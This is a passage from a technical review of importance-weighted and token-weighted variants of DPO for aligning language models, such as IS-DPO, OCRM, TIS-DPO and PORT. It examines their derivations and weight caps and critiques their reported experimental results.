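| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 | 1.00 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives B about 97% of the probability, and a KL penalty would move some of it back to A. The unweighted penalty instead moves probability from both A and B to C and D. Multiplying by $w$ corrects this because it turns an average over the reference policy's pairs into one over the current policy's pairs.

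### What the theorem assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs freshly sampled from the current policy. They also prove that the weighted squared term has the same gradient as the KL divergence, apart from a factor of two that their proof drops. They hold the weight fixed when taking this gradient, as WPO does.

The theorem requires that the reference policy wrote both responses independently and that the reference and current policies can produce the same set of responses. Language models formally meet the second condition because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, a softmax output gives every text some probability. But an unbiased estimate can be useless if the dataset contains almost nothing that the current policy would write.

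The result concerns the on-policy DPO loss, so it also doesn't show that the weights restore maximum-likelihood estimation. If the policy can fit Bradley-Terry labels exactly, the weights can help only by changing the path that training takes.

### A cap on the weight

A product of ratios over hundreds of tokens can be enormous, so Nguyen and colleagues limit it with a constant $\epsilon$. The preprint gives the rule as the maximum of the product and $\epsilon$. Taken literally, this is a floor, which would raise every weight below $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and leave larger weights unchanged.

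The rest of the evidence points to a cap. The abstract that Nguyen and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 describes clipping the ratio "to a maximum value", and the preprint's abstract uses the same words. In their ablation, a larger $\epsilon$ let the policy move further from the reference, which is what loosening a cap would do. The rule that fits this description is

$$w = \min\big(g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)\,g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l),\;\epsilon\big).$$

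The best reported setting was $\log\epsilon = 1$, or $\epsilon \approx 2.7$. With the cap, pairs with products of 20 and 0.01 get weights of 2.7 and 0.01, whereas the printed formula would give them weights of 20 and 2.7. Anyone reimplementing the method from the preprint should check which version the code uses.

A cap trades variance for bias. Writing $\rho$ for the uncapped weight and $\ell$ for the pair's loss, the capped average falls short of the target average by

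$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\max(0,\,1-\epsilon/\rho)\,\ell\,\big].$$

The missing part comes entirely from pairs with weights above $\epsilon$, which training has made much more probable. In return, the average squared contribution of a pair is at most $\epsilon$ times what it would be if pairs were sampled directly from the target.

### How few pairs still count

Suppose four pairs have weights of 20, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Dividing the square of their sum (about 446) by the sum of their squares (about 401) gives an effective sample size of 1.1 out of 4, because the first pair has 95% of the total weight.

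The table shows how several remedies change these weights. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between zero and one. A relative ratio divides the target policy's probability by a mixture of the sampling policy's probability, with share $\alpha$, and the target's own, with share $1-\alpha$. This keeps every weight below $1/(1-\alpha)$. Ackermann and colleagues use both methods, with the values shown in the table.

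| Treatment | Resulting weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Cap at 2.7 | 2.7, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1.7 |
| Cap at 1 | 1, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 2.2 |
| Flattening, $\eta = 0.5$ | 4.5, 1, 0.32, 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Flattening, $\eta = 0.001$ | 1.003, 1, 0.998, 0.995 | 4.0 |
| Relative ratio, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 6.9, 1, 0.11, 0.01 | 1.3 |

Capping the weights at 1 stops the first pair from dominating, but the last two still contribute almost nothing. Lowering the cap to 0.01 would make all four weights equal, which is ordinary DPO with the loss multiplied by 0.01.

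A rough calculation shows how soon uncapped weights fail. If the log-ratios of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that still count is about

$$\frac{\text{effective sample size}}{\text{number of pairs}} \approx e^{-4D}, \qquad D = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

| KL divergence from the reference | Share of pairs that still count |
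|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.03% |

At a divergence of 2, a dataset of 60,000 pairs would be equivalent to about 20 pairs. The divergence is measured over a whole response, so a 200-token answer reaches 2 when the log-ratio averages only 0.01 per token. Weighting tokens separately avoids the long product but relies on a different approximation. For whole responses, the cap largely determines how the method behaves, and the theorem's unbiased estimate applies only early in training.

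### What IS-DPO achieved

All the experiments used Llama 3.2 3B after supervised fine-tuning. Besides DPO, Nguyen and colleagues compared IS-DPO with three methods meant to limit over-optimisation:

- RPO adds a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability.
- χ-PO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which restrains large ratios more strongly.
- Length-DPO penalises differences in length.

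The controlled test used TL;DR summaries. Scores from a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B served as the ground truth, both for labelling the pairs and for evaluating the results. They matched human preferences on about 75% of held-out pairs. Training ran for two epochs with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 and three random seeds. The win rate was how often the trained model's summaries scored higher than the chosen summaries in the dataset.

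At $\beta = 0.01$, every method except IS-DPO and χ-PO over-optimised. Their win rates peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. IS-DPO's win rate kept improving or stayed flat, at a much lower divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO instead moved further from the reference than the other methods and scored higher. It had the highest average win rate at every $\beta$, and reached about 92% with the best cap.

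Nguyen and colleagues report that IS-DPO settles where the square root of the KL divergence is about 5.5, a divergence of about 30. Their printed formula for estimating the divergence has one ratio inverted, which would inflate the figure if their code followed it. But even a divergence of about 3 would be far too large for uncapped weights to be useful.

The dialogue and instruction-following models were trained for one epoch with $\beta = 0.05$. Responses from the models trained on HH were compared with the dataset's chosen responses. The models trained on UltraFeedback were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for which a judge model scores the answers out of ten.

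| Method | HH, reward model | HH, GPT judge | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| Length-DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χ-PO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The gain of about three points over DPO on HH appears with both judges, and the standard deviations across seeds are below one point. But GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, judged responses to only 256 prompts, and a win rate near 73% on that many prompts has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Using the same prompts for both methods makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that.

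On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO beats DPO by 0.52 points, or about four of the 805 prompts, but does worse than χ-PO. The AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench results have no measure of spread. The evidence for IS-DPO therefore comes from the summarisation curves and HH, and there is little support for a gain on instruction-following benchmarks.

### When another model wrote the pairs

The ratio of current to reference probability is an importance ratio only if the reference policy generated the responses. Other models generated the responses in HH and UltraFeedback. For the TL;DR test, Nguyen and colleagues describe new labels but don't mention generating new summaries with their reference policy.

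With a different sampling policy $\mu$, the weights estimate the average loss on responses drawn in proportion to

$$\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the original data, weighted towards responses that training has made more probable. At the first step it is just the original data, even if the current policy would never generate any of it. The table shows the four-response example after training has reached the optimal policy, with a sampler that produces all four responses equally often.

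| Response | Share in the data | Share under the current policy | Share after weighting by current ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 54% | 22% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 61% |
| C | 25% | 4% | 8% |
| D | 25% | 12% | 8% |

The weights double B's proper share and cut A's to less than half. With this uniform sampler, WPO's raw probabilities would give exactly the right shares.

A gap between the reference policy and the preference data harms DPO even without weights. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, warn that preference data written by models can shift the training distribution away from what people value. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), DPO reached a safety rate of 71.8% when it started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on text close to the preference data, and 55.4% when it started from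 one fine-tuned on general instructions. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples from the current policy, scored above 99% from both. IS-DPO cannot correct for such a gap because its weights equal one at the start of training regardless of the gap.

The full correction needs each response's probability under $\mu$. Experimenters who generate their own pairs can record it when they sample the responses. Those using an existing dataset could fine-tune a model on all its responses, chosen and rejected, and use that model's probabilities as the denominator. But small errors in the token probabilities multiply over a long response, so the estimated weights could be far off. Another standard approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the current policy's responses from those in the dataset, and calculate the ratio from its odds. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly,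 as it may when another family of models generated the data, the estimated weights will again be extreme.

### How much is early stopping?

The weights could also help regardless of who wrote the pairs. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 4. The pair's weight is then $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The next table compares update strength for three pairs at $\beta = 0.05$, with the weight capped at 2.7.

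| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Capped weight | DPO's own factor $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ | Weight × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −4 | 0.0025 | 0.475 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.49 | 1.3 |

Ordinary DPO continues to update on the second pair at almost full strength, because a gap of 2 in log-ratios gives a margin of only 0.1. IS-DPO has practically stopped using the pair because both of its responses have become improbable, not because the model has learned the label any better.

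Nguyen and colleagues also offer this explanation. They measured the average ratio of current to reference probability and found that it fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs contributed much to the updates. They call this implicit early stopping and attribute it to responses that the current policy can produce but the reference policy cannot. But a softmax model gives every text some probability, so the more accurate explanation is that the dataset is finite and the current policy has moved away from it.

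AdamW rescales updates, which could in principle offset the shrinkage caused by falling weights. With its usual settings, it bases this rescaling on squared gradients averaged over roughly the last 1,000 steps, and one pass through 60,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 940 steps. Falling weights can therefore shrink the updates faster than AdamW restores them.

The training curves partly support early stopping as the cause of the benefit. At $\beta = 0.01$, IS-DPO's divergence levels off and its win rate stays up while DPO's falls, as we would expect from early stopping. But at $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO moves further from the reference than its competitors. Stopping sooner cannot cause that, though the extra weight on pairs like the third one in the table might.

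The claim that early stopping accounts for much of the benefit at small $\beta$ is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one. A direct test would compare IS-DPO's final model with DPO's best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation prompts. Another would drop each pair once its combined log-ratio fell below a threshold and leave all other pairs at a weight of one. If DPO's best checkpoint or the thresholded version matched IS-DPO, the importance ratio would be acting mainly as a stopping rule, though it would still remove the need for a validation set.

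### Correcting the reward model instead

Ackermann and colleagues, who objected to WPO's missing denominator, use the full ratio in reward modelling. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), is designed for classic RLHF, where PPO trains the policy against a separate reward model. As the policy changes, it produces responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, so the scores become less reliable. Because the reward model usually cannot represent the true human reward, they treat the problem as covariate shift with a misspecified model.

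OCRM alternates between two steps:

1. Train the reward model on the original pairs, weighting each by the product of its responses' ratios of current to original probability.
2. Train the policy against that reward model for 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the policy from the previous round.

The method needs no new labels or responses for the reward model. In the main run, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. The researchers had sampled all the pairs from the fine-tuned model themselves, so the importance ratio's denominator was correct and available.

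Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model's error shrinks with more data, but their bound on that error is proportional to the largest possible weight. Unmodified weights worked well in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward model. Three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stopped improving. For language models, they combined flattening at $\eta = 0.001$ with a relative ratio at $\alpha = 0.9$.

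These settings nearly remove the weighting. The relative ratio cannot exceed 10, and flattening reduces 10 to 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less probable still gets a weight of about 0.90. Ackermann and colleagues liken the setting to a geometric mean of token ratios, but for their 106-token responses that would require $\eta \approx 0.009$, almost ten times the value they use.

The method nevertheless did well. The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference responses, judged by the model that labelled the training pairs. The OCRM column is for three rounds.

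| Task and model | DPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row reports an average over several seeds, and the 6.9-billion-parameter run used GRPO, a relative of PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the outputs, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4%.

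An ablation suggests that most of OCRM's improvement over PPO comes from updating the reference for the KL penalty rather than from the importance weights. In a single-seed run, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Updating the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Full OCRM reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so the corrected reward model added between one and four points. Changing $\eta$ alone moved the result by about four points, in no consistent direction. The ablations also omit the most useful comparison, a reward model retrained with every weight equal to one. The results are therefore only weak evidence for importance weighting in language models, though they are good evidence for updating the KL reference during training.

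### Weights over labels and over deployment data

Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO) also carries the name of importance sampling, but it does not change which responses count. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, treat the two possible orderings of a pair as two actions. The current policy picks the ordering with $y_w$ first with probability

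$$q_\theta = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)},$$

and the action earns a reward of one if it agrees with the label. As the data contain both orderings of every pair, the sampling probability of each is one half. The importance ratio is then $2q_\theta$ or $2(1-q_\theta)$, and averaging over both orderings cancels the factor of two. What remains is to maximise the average of $q_\theta$. The weights add no variance, because the calculation covers both actions exactly, but the responses still come from the original sampling policy.

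The gradient of $q_\theta$ has a factor of $q_\theta(1-q_\theta)$, which is close to zero when the model ranks a pair confidently, even if the ranking is wrong. At $q_\theta = 0.01$ the factor is 0.0099, whereas the usual logistic loss gives 0.99. Jiang and colleagues found that MPO learned more slowly than DPO for this reason, and they suggest starting with the logistic version and switching later.

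MPO replaces the reference model with further training on the fine-tuning data and, optionally, on pretraining data. With Mistral 7B and HH pairs, it matched DPO's average accuracy of 62.0% on standard benchmarks. In another run, the model learned first from mathematics examples and then from HH. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.8% to 58.9% with DPO and rose to 67.1% with MPO. MPO probably avoided the drop because it continued to train on the mathematics examples during preference training, so the result is weak evidence about importance sampling.

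IW-DPO addresses a shift between the training data and the conditions in which people will use the model. Lodkaew (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, designed it to handle simultaneous changes in prompts, responses and labels without specifying in advance which has changed. Lodkaew's 2025 poster describes three simulated cases. In the first, the training data mix harmful and harmless responses when only harmless ones are wanted. The second mixes science-fiction and science prompts for a science assistant, and the third mixes American and Indian preference labels for a model meant for Indian users. Win rates improved more in the first two cases than in the third.

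Weights based on policy ratios cannot correct the third case. Suppose Indian raters prefer one response with probability 0.8, American raters prefer it with probability 0.2, and three quarters of the labels are American. The response then wins 35% of comparisons in the training data. IS-DPO gives the pair the same weight whichever response won, so it cannot change that share. Weighting wins by $0.8/0.35 \approx 2.3$ and losses by $0.2/0.65 \approx 0.31$ restores the Indian raters' 80%, but computing those weights requires some labels from the intended users.

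Researchers have also applied importance-weighted DPO to diffusion models, which generate images, using ratios for the steps that turn noise into a picture.

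## Weighting tokens inside each response

So far, every token in a pair has had the same weight. But a chosen response can contain a wrong date, which DPO makes more probable along with the rest of the response. A rejected solution to a maths problem can contain correct arithmetic before its mistake, and DPO makes both less probable. A single weight for the pair can make these effects larger or smaller, but it can't treat the date or the arithmetic differently from the rest of the response.

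Several methods therefore give each token its own weight. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the weights can go inside the sum. Let $g_t(y)$ be the current probability of token $t$ in response $y$ divided by its reference probability. The weighted margin is

$$\Delta^{\text{token}}_\theta = \beta\sum_t u_t \log g_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_t v_t \log g_t(y_l),$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the weights of the chosen and rejected tokens. Setting them all to one gives ordinary DPO.

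Token weights, unlike pair weights, change the margin and therefore the preference probability that the model fits, so they can change the solution even in the ideal case.

### The ideal dataset behind TIS-DPO

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) derive token weights from importance sampling. They imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token comes from a distribution with the same expected reward $R^*$ after any prompt and partial response. Every position would then deserve equal weight. Chosen and rejected responses have separate ideal datasets, and $R^*$ should be higher for the chosen responses.

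Among the distributions with the required expected reward, they pick the one closest to the real data in KL divergence. If $D$ is the real distribution of the next token and $r_t$ is the token's reward, the solution is

$$D^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \frac{D(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{w_t}, \qquad w_t = k\,e^{\mu r_t}.$$

The constant $k$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\mu$ takes whatever value produces $R^*$.

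The importance ratio is therefore $1/w_t$. It multiplies the reward in a token-level reinforcement learning objective but not the KL penalty, so it has the same effect on the solution as multiplying $\beta$ by $w_t$. Solving for the reward, as in DPO, then multiplies the token's log-ratio by $w_t$. The final loss also subtracts a weighted difference in KL divergences from the margin, but this term made little difference in the experiments.

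The practical method follows this derivation only loosely. Liu, Bai and colleagues fix $k$ at 1 and $\mu$ at 1 for chosen tokens and −1 for rejected ones. With a fixed $\mu$, the expected reward still varies from position to position. The signs of $\mu$ also move the two values of $R^*$ in the wrong directions. For example, if two next tokens are equally common and have rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is 0.5 in the real data, 0.27 in the ideal chosen data and 0.73 in the ideal rejected data. The derivation also treats $w_t$ as fixed at each position, although $w_t$ depends on which token appears there. The weights are easier to justify as a heuristic that emphasises good tokens in chosen responses and bad tokens in rejected ones.

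### Estimating token rewards with two models

Nobody observes token rewards, so TIS-DPO compares a model that favours good responses, $\pi^+$, with one that favours bad responses, $\pi^-$. The reward estimate is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$ for the token, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. The weight is the exponential of this estimate for a chosen token and of its negative for a rejected token. There are three ways to obtain the two models:

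- **Prompts, TIS-DPO(P).** The same model runs with opposite instructions, such as to be a harmless or a harmful assistant.
- **Fine-tuning, TIS-DPO(S).** One copy trains on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones.
- **DPO, TIS-DPO(D).** One copy trains with DPO on the original pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

Suppose a prompt asks who wrote *Frankenstein*. The chosen response is "Mary Shelley, 1820", which has the wrong year, and the rejected response is "Percy Shelley, poet". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

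| Response | Token | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | Log-ratio | After limiting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Mary | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 1.50 | 4.48 |
| Chosen | Shelley | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Chosen | 1820 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | −0.50 | 0.61 |
| Rejected | Percy | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 | −0.50 | 1.65 |
| Rejected | Shelley | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rejected | poet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

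The loss pushes "Mary" up 7.4 times as strongly as "1820". It still pushes "1820" up because all the weights are positive, so the method weakens the training signal on a wrong token without reversing it. A chosen token can count up to 4.5 times as much as in DPO, but a rejected token only up to 1.65 times.

### Token reward and policy conformity

WPO weights a response by its probability under the current policy, whereas TIS-DPO weights a token by how much more probable it is under a good model than under a bad one. In TIS-DPO, "Mary" has a weight of 4.48 whether the current policy gives it a probability of 90% or 1%. TIS-DPO's weights also stay fixed during training.

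The DPO-based version is connected to the optimal policy because, if both preliminary DPO runs reached their ideal solutions, $\pi^+$ would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and $\pi^-$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-r/\beta}$. For a whole response, $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$ would then be $2r/\beta$ plus a constant. TIS-DPO in effect divides this reward signal among the tokens and limits each token's share.

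But the weights do not restore maximum-likelihood estimation of the optimal policy, and errors in the contrasting models carry over to the trained policy. Suppose two one-token responses are equally good, but such errors give them log-ratios of 0.5 and −0.5. Both tokens have a weight of 1.65 when the first response wins and 0.61 when the second wins. With unlimited data, ordinary DPO would learn that the responses are equally good, but the weighted loss has its minimum at an implicit reward gap of 0.75, which corresponds to a 68% preference for the first response.

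### Results by estimation method

Liu, Bai and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on HH and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about safety and helpfulness. The table gives the share of the models' answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classed as safe. KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad.

| Method | Llama 2, PKU | Llama 2, HH | Mistral, PKU | Mistral, HH |
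|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
| PPO | 78.7% | 71.2% | 84.3% | 65.0% |
| KTO | 79.8% | 57.2% | 85.5% | 65.8% |
| TIS-DPO(P) | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
| TIS-DPO(S) | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO(D) | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with DPO's on the original test data. The DPO-based version won 79% to 85% of comparisons, the fine-tuned version 67% to 71% and the prompt-based version 48% to 52%. The DPO-based version gained only 0.2 to 0.4 points on MT-Bench, so most of the improvement was in safety.

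The fine-tuned and DPO-based versions have identical HH safety rates for the two base models. For Llama 2, the prompt-based version matches TDPO, another token-level method, on all eight scores other than win rates. At least one of these rows may contain a copying error.

The prompt-based version did better when the model had generated the pairs itself, with 68.3% safe answers compared with 49.8% for DPO. Liu, Bai and colleagues think a model is worse at scoring tokens in text unlike its own. If so, policy conformity would matter for estimating these weights, even though it does not appear in the formula.

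There is less evidence on instruction-following. With Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned version to DPO in 62.5% of comparisons and the DPO-based version to DPO in 69.2%. The two versions scored 6.9 and 7.3 on MT-Bench, and DPO scored 6.6. Liu, Bai and colleagues did not report AlpacaEval 2 results.

Ablations on Llama 2 support the claim that the choice of tokens matters. With equal weights, the safety rate fell from 96.7% to 74.9%, close to DPO's. Doubling or halving all the weights changed the rate by at most 1.5 points, so the overall scale is unlikely to explain the gain. Random weights gave only 21%, but they ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, so a quarter of them would have been negative and trained tokens in the wrong direction. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would have been a fairer control.

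### PORT and the ranks of token probabilities

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, designed token weights for datasets with some wrong labels. Their method compares the chosen and rejected tokens at the same position. It ranks all token probabilities in a batch under the current policy and writes $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ for the two tokens' percentile ranks, from 0 to 1. Both tokens then get the weight

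$$w_t = \gamma\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big), \qquad \gamma = 1.5,\quad \rho = 0.3.$$

If "Percy" is at the 80th percentile and "Mary" at the 30th, the weight is 1.29, compared with 1.74 if the ranks are reversed. The rule lowers the weight when the rejected token is probable and the chosen one is improbable, because that pattern may mean the label is wrong. If the label is right, as it is here, the lower weight slows the correction of a real mistake. Comparing tokens by position is also crude, because the tenth words of two different answers may be unrelated.

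PORT's weights, unlike TIS-DPO's, depend on the current policy. They rise with the chosen token's probability, as in WPO, but fall with the rejected token's probability. Zhou and colleagues found that most of WPO's benefit came from giving more weight to probable rejected responses, the opposite of PORT's adjustment. Wrong labels could explain the difference, since PORT's main comparisons all use data with flipped or uncertain labels.

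PORT's theoretical guarantee concerns the bias that wrong labels add to the average gradient. Minimising an upper bound on this bias gives weights proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that the label is wrong, $\delta_t$ is the difference between the two tokens' log-ratios, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weighting. Since $\eta$ is unknown and the gradients are expensive, PORT substitutes the gap in ranks. Across 8,752 tokens, the gap had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The theorem does not cover this substitute.

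Even the ideal weights reduce the bias only under certain conditions. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, Zhu, Wei and colleagues' sufficient condition requires the average of $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ on correctly labelled pairs to fall below 0.3. This average starts at 0.5, so the guarantee does not apply early in training.

PORT was tested on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 7B model trained with PORT to the starting model in 67.6% of comparisons, against 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a method that selects pairs during training. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 53.6%, 46.3% and 53.8%. PORT clearly beat DPO with both models, but it beat SamS only with Llama 2 7B. The baselines did not include TIS-DPO.

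On HH, PORT gave safe answers to 55 of 100 prompts, DPO to 42 and SamS to 53. Answers did not have to be useful for the classifier to count them as safe. For example, it classified as harmless a long description of Mother's Day given in response to a question about pushing a sister into a river.

It is also unclear how much the token ranks contribute. PORT's weights can only range from about 1.1 to 2.0. If they average about 1.5, the method is close to ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.15$, whereas the DPO-based baselines used 0.1. In the hyperparameter search, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the validation margin, while changing $\rho$ moved it by at most 17%. A DPO run with $\beta = 0.15$ would be a more informative baseline.

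### Gradients, attention and optimal transport

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how strongly each token affects the model's top prediction at the end of the response. They mix these scores with a bell curve that favours the middle of the text. Neither the scores nor the curve depends on which response was preferred. They also reran TIS-DPO, which averaged 61.1 across three base models and six benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 62.3 for their own method, which adds a second loss term. This is useful independent evidence for TIS-DPO, though the averages are reported without a measure of spread.

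Gradients can also show whether penalising a rejected token would undo what the model learns from chosen responses. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) compares each rejected token's gradient with those of the chosen responses and reduces the penalty where they point the same way. Its average score over 11 benchmarks was 0.97 points higher than DPO's. The formula limits every rejected token's weight to between 0.27 and 0.73, so it also weakens the penalty on the whole rejected response. Comparing the method with a constant weight of about 0.5 would help separate the two effects.

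In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the starting model to choose the better response and derive each token's weight from the attention it receives as the model answers. They report beating SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model, by up to 4 points on AlpacaEval. However, words such as "True", "No" and "Neutral" receive some of the largest weights, so the attention may partly reflect the form of the judging task.

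Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, instead favour content that both responses share, giving more weight to tokens with close counterparts in the other response. They find these counterparts with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Here the points are the model's internal representations of each response's tokens. This weighting conflicts with GAW-PO, which would often reduce the penalty on a rejected token that supports the same content as the chosen response.

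Their ablation also shows how easily length control can pass for better token selection. The method gives both responses the same total weight, equal to the length of the shorter one. With Llama 3 8B trained on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 results were:

| Weighting | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.14% | 51.52% |
| Equal weights within each response, same total for both | 52.60% | 46.36% |
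| Optimal transport weights | 53.37% | 47.58% |

Equalising the totals accounts for 4.46 of the 5.23 points gained over DPO on the length-controlled measure. Choosing the tokens adds only 0.77 points.

### The cost of the extra models

The fine-tuned and DPO-based versions of TIS-DPO train two additional models of the same size as the policy, then use both to score the dataset. Liu, Bai and colleagues estimate the total computation at about three times that of one DPO epoch. When they trained DPO for three epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF, its safety rate reached 79.8%, compared with 89.6% and 96.7% for the two TIS-DPO versions after one epoch. Extra passes through the data therefore do not explain the difference.

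The prompt-based version avoids the extra training but lost most of the benefit on existing datasets. Huang and colleagues' method needs two additional forward passes per pair, while PORT reuses probabilities that DPO already computes. GAW-PO needs a gradient for every rejected token. To make this practical, Dutulescu and colleagues compute the gradients once, before training, in a small adapter attached to the model.

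## Choosing between reweighting old pairs and generating new ones

Reweighting cannot add a good response that the dataset lacks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. As with the similar result of Kim, Bai and colleagues, the step actually leaves the response's score unchanged, and its probability can still change because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose B, the best response in the four-response example, is missing from the data, and training raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers C's and D's by 0.25 each. B's probability then falls from 10% to about 8%.

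When good responses are rare but not absent, learning is slower. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, with Bradley-Terry labels. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy's responses cover the optimal policy's, and let $R$ bound the distance between the two policies' parameters. In the worst case, any estimator, weighted or not, needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs from a fixed dataset to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. If the latest policy generates each new batch, the total is about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fixed dataset needs about 100,000 pairs and the new batches need about 10,000 in total, ignoring constants. The result requires batches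 large enough for the policy to learn something in the first round, and a judge whose labels follow the true preferences.

### What better chosen responses add

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that DPO learns when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

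If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward, although they present the formula as free of that assumption. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the solution is $\pi_w$, so the trained model is only as good as the chosen responses. The rejected responses matter less once they are clearly bad, because a response that is far more common among the rejected than among the chosen already gets almost no probability, and making it even more common among the rejected changes little.

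A second result covers fixed chosen responses paired with fresh rejected ones from the current policy. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately

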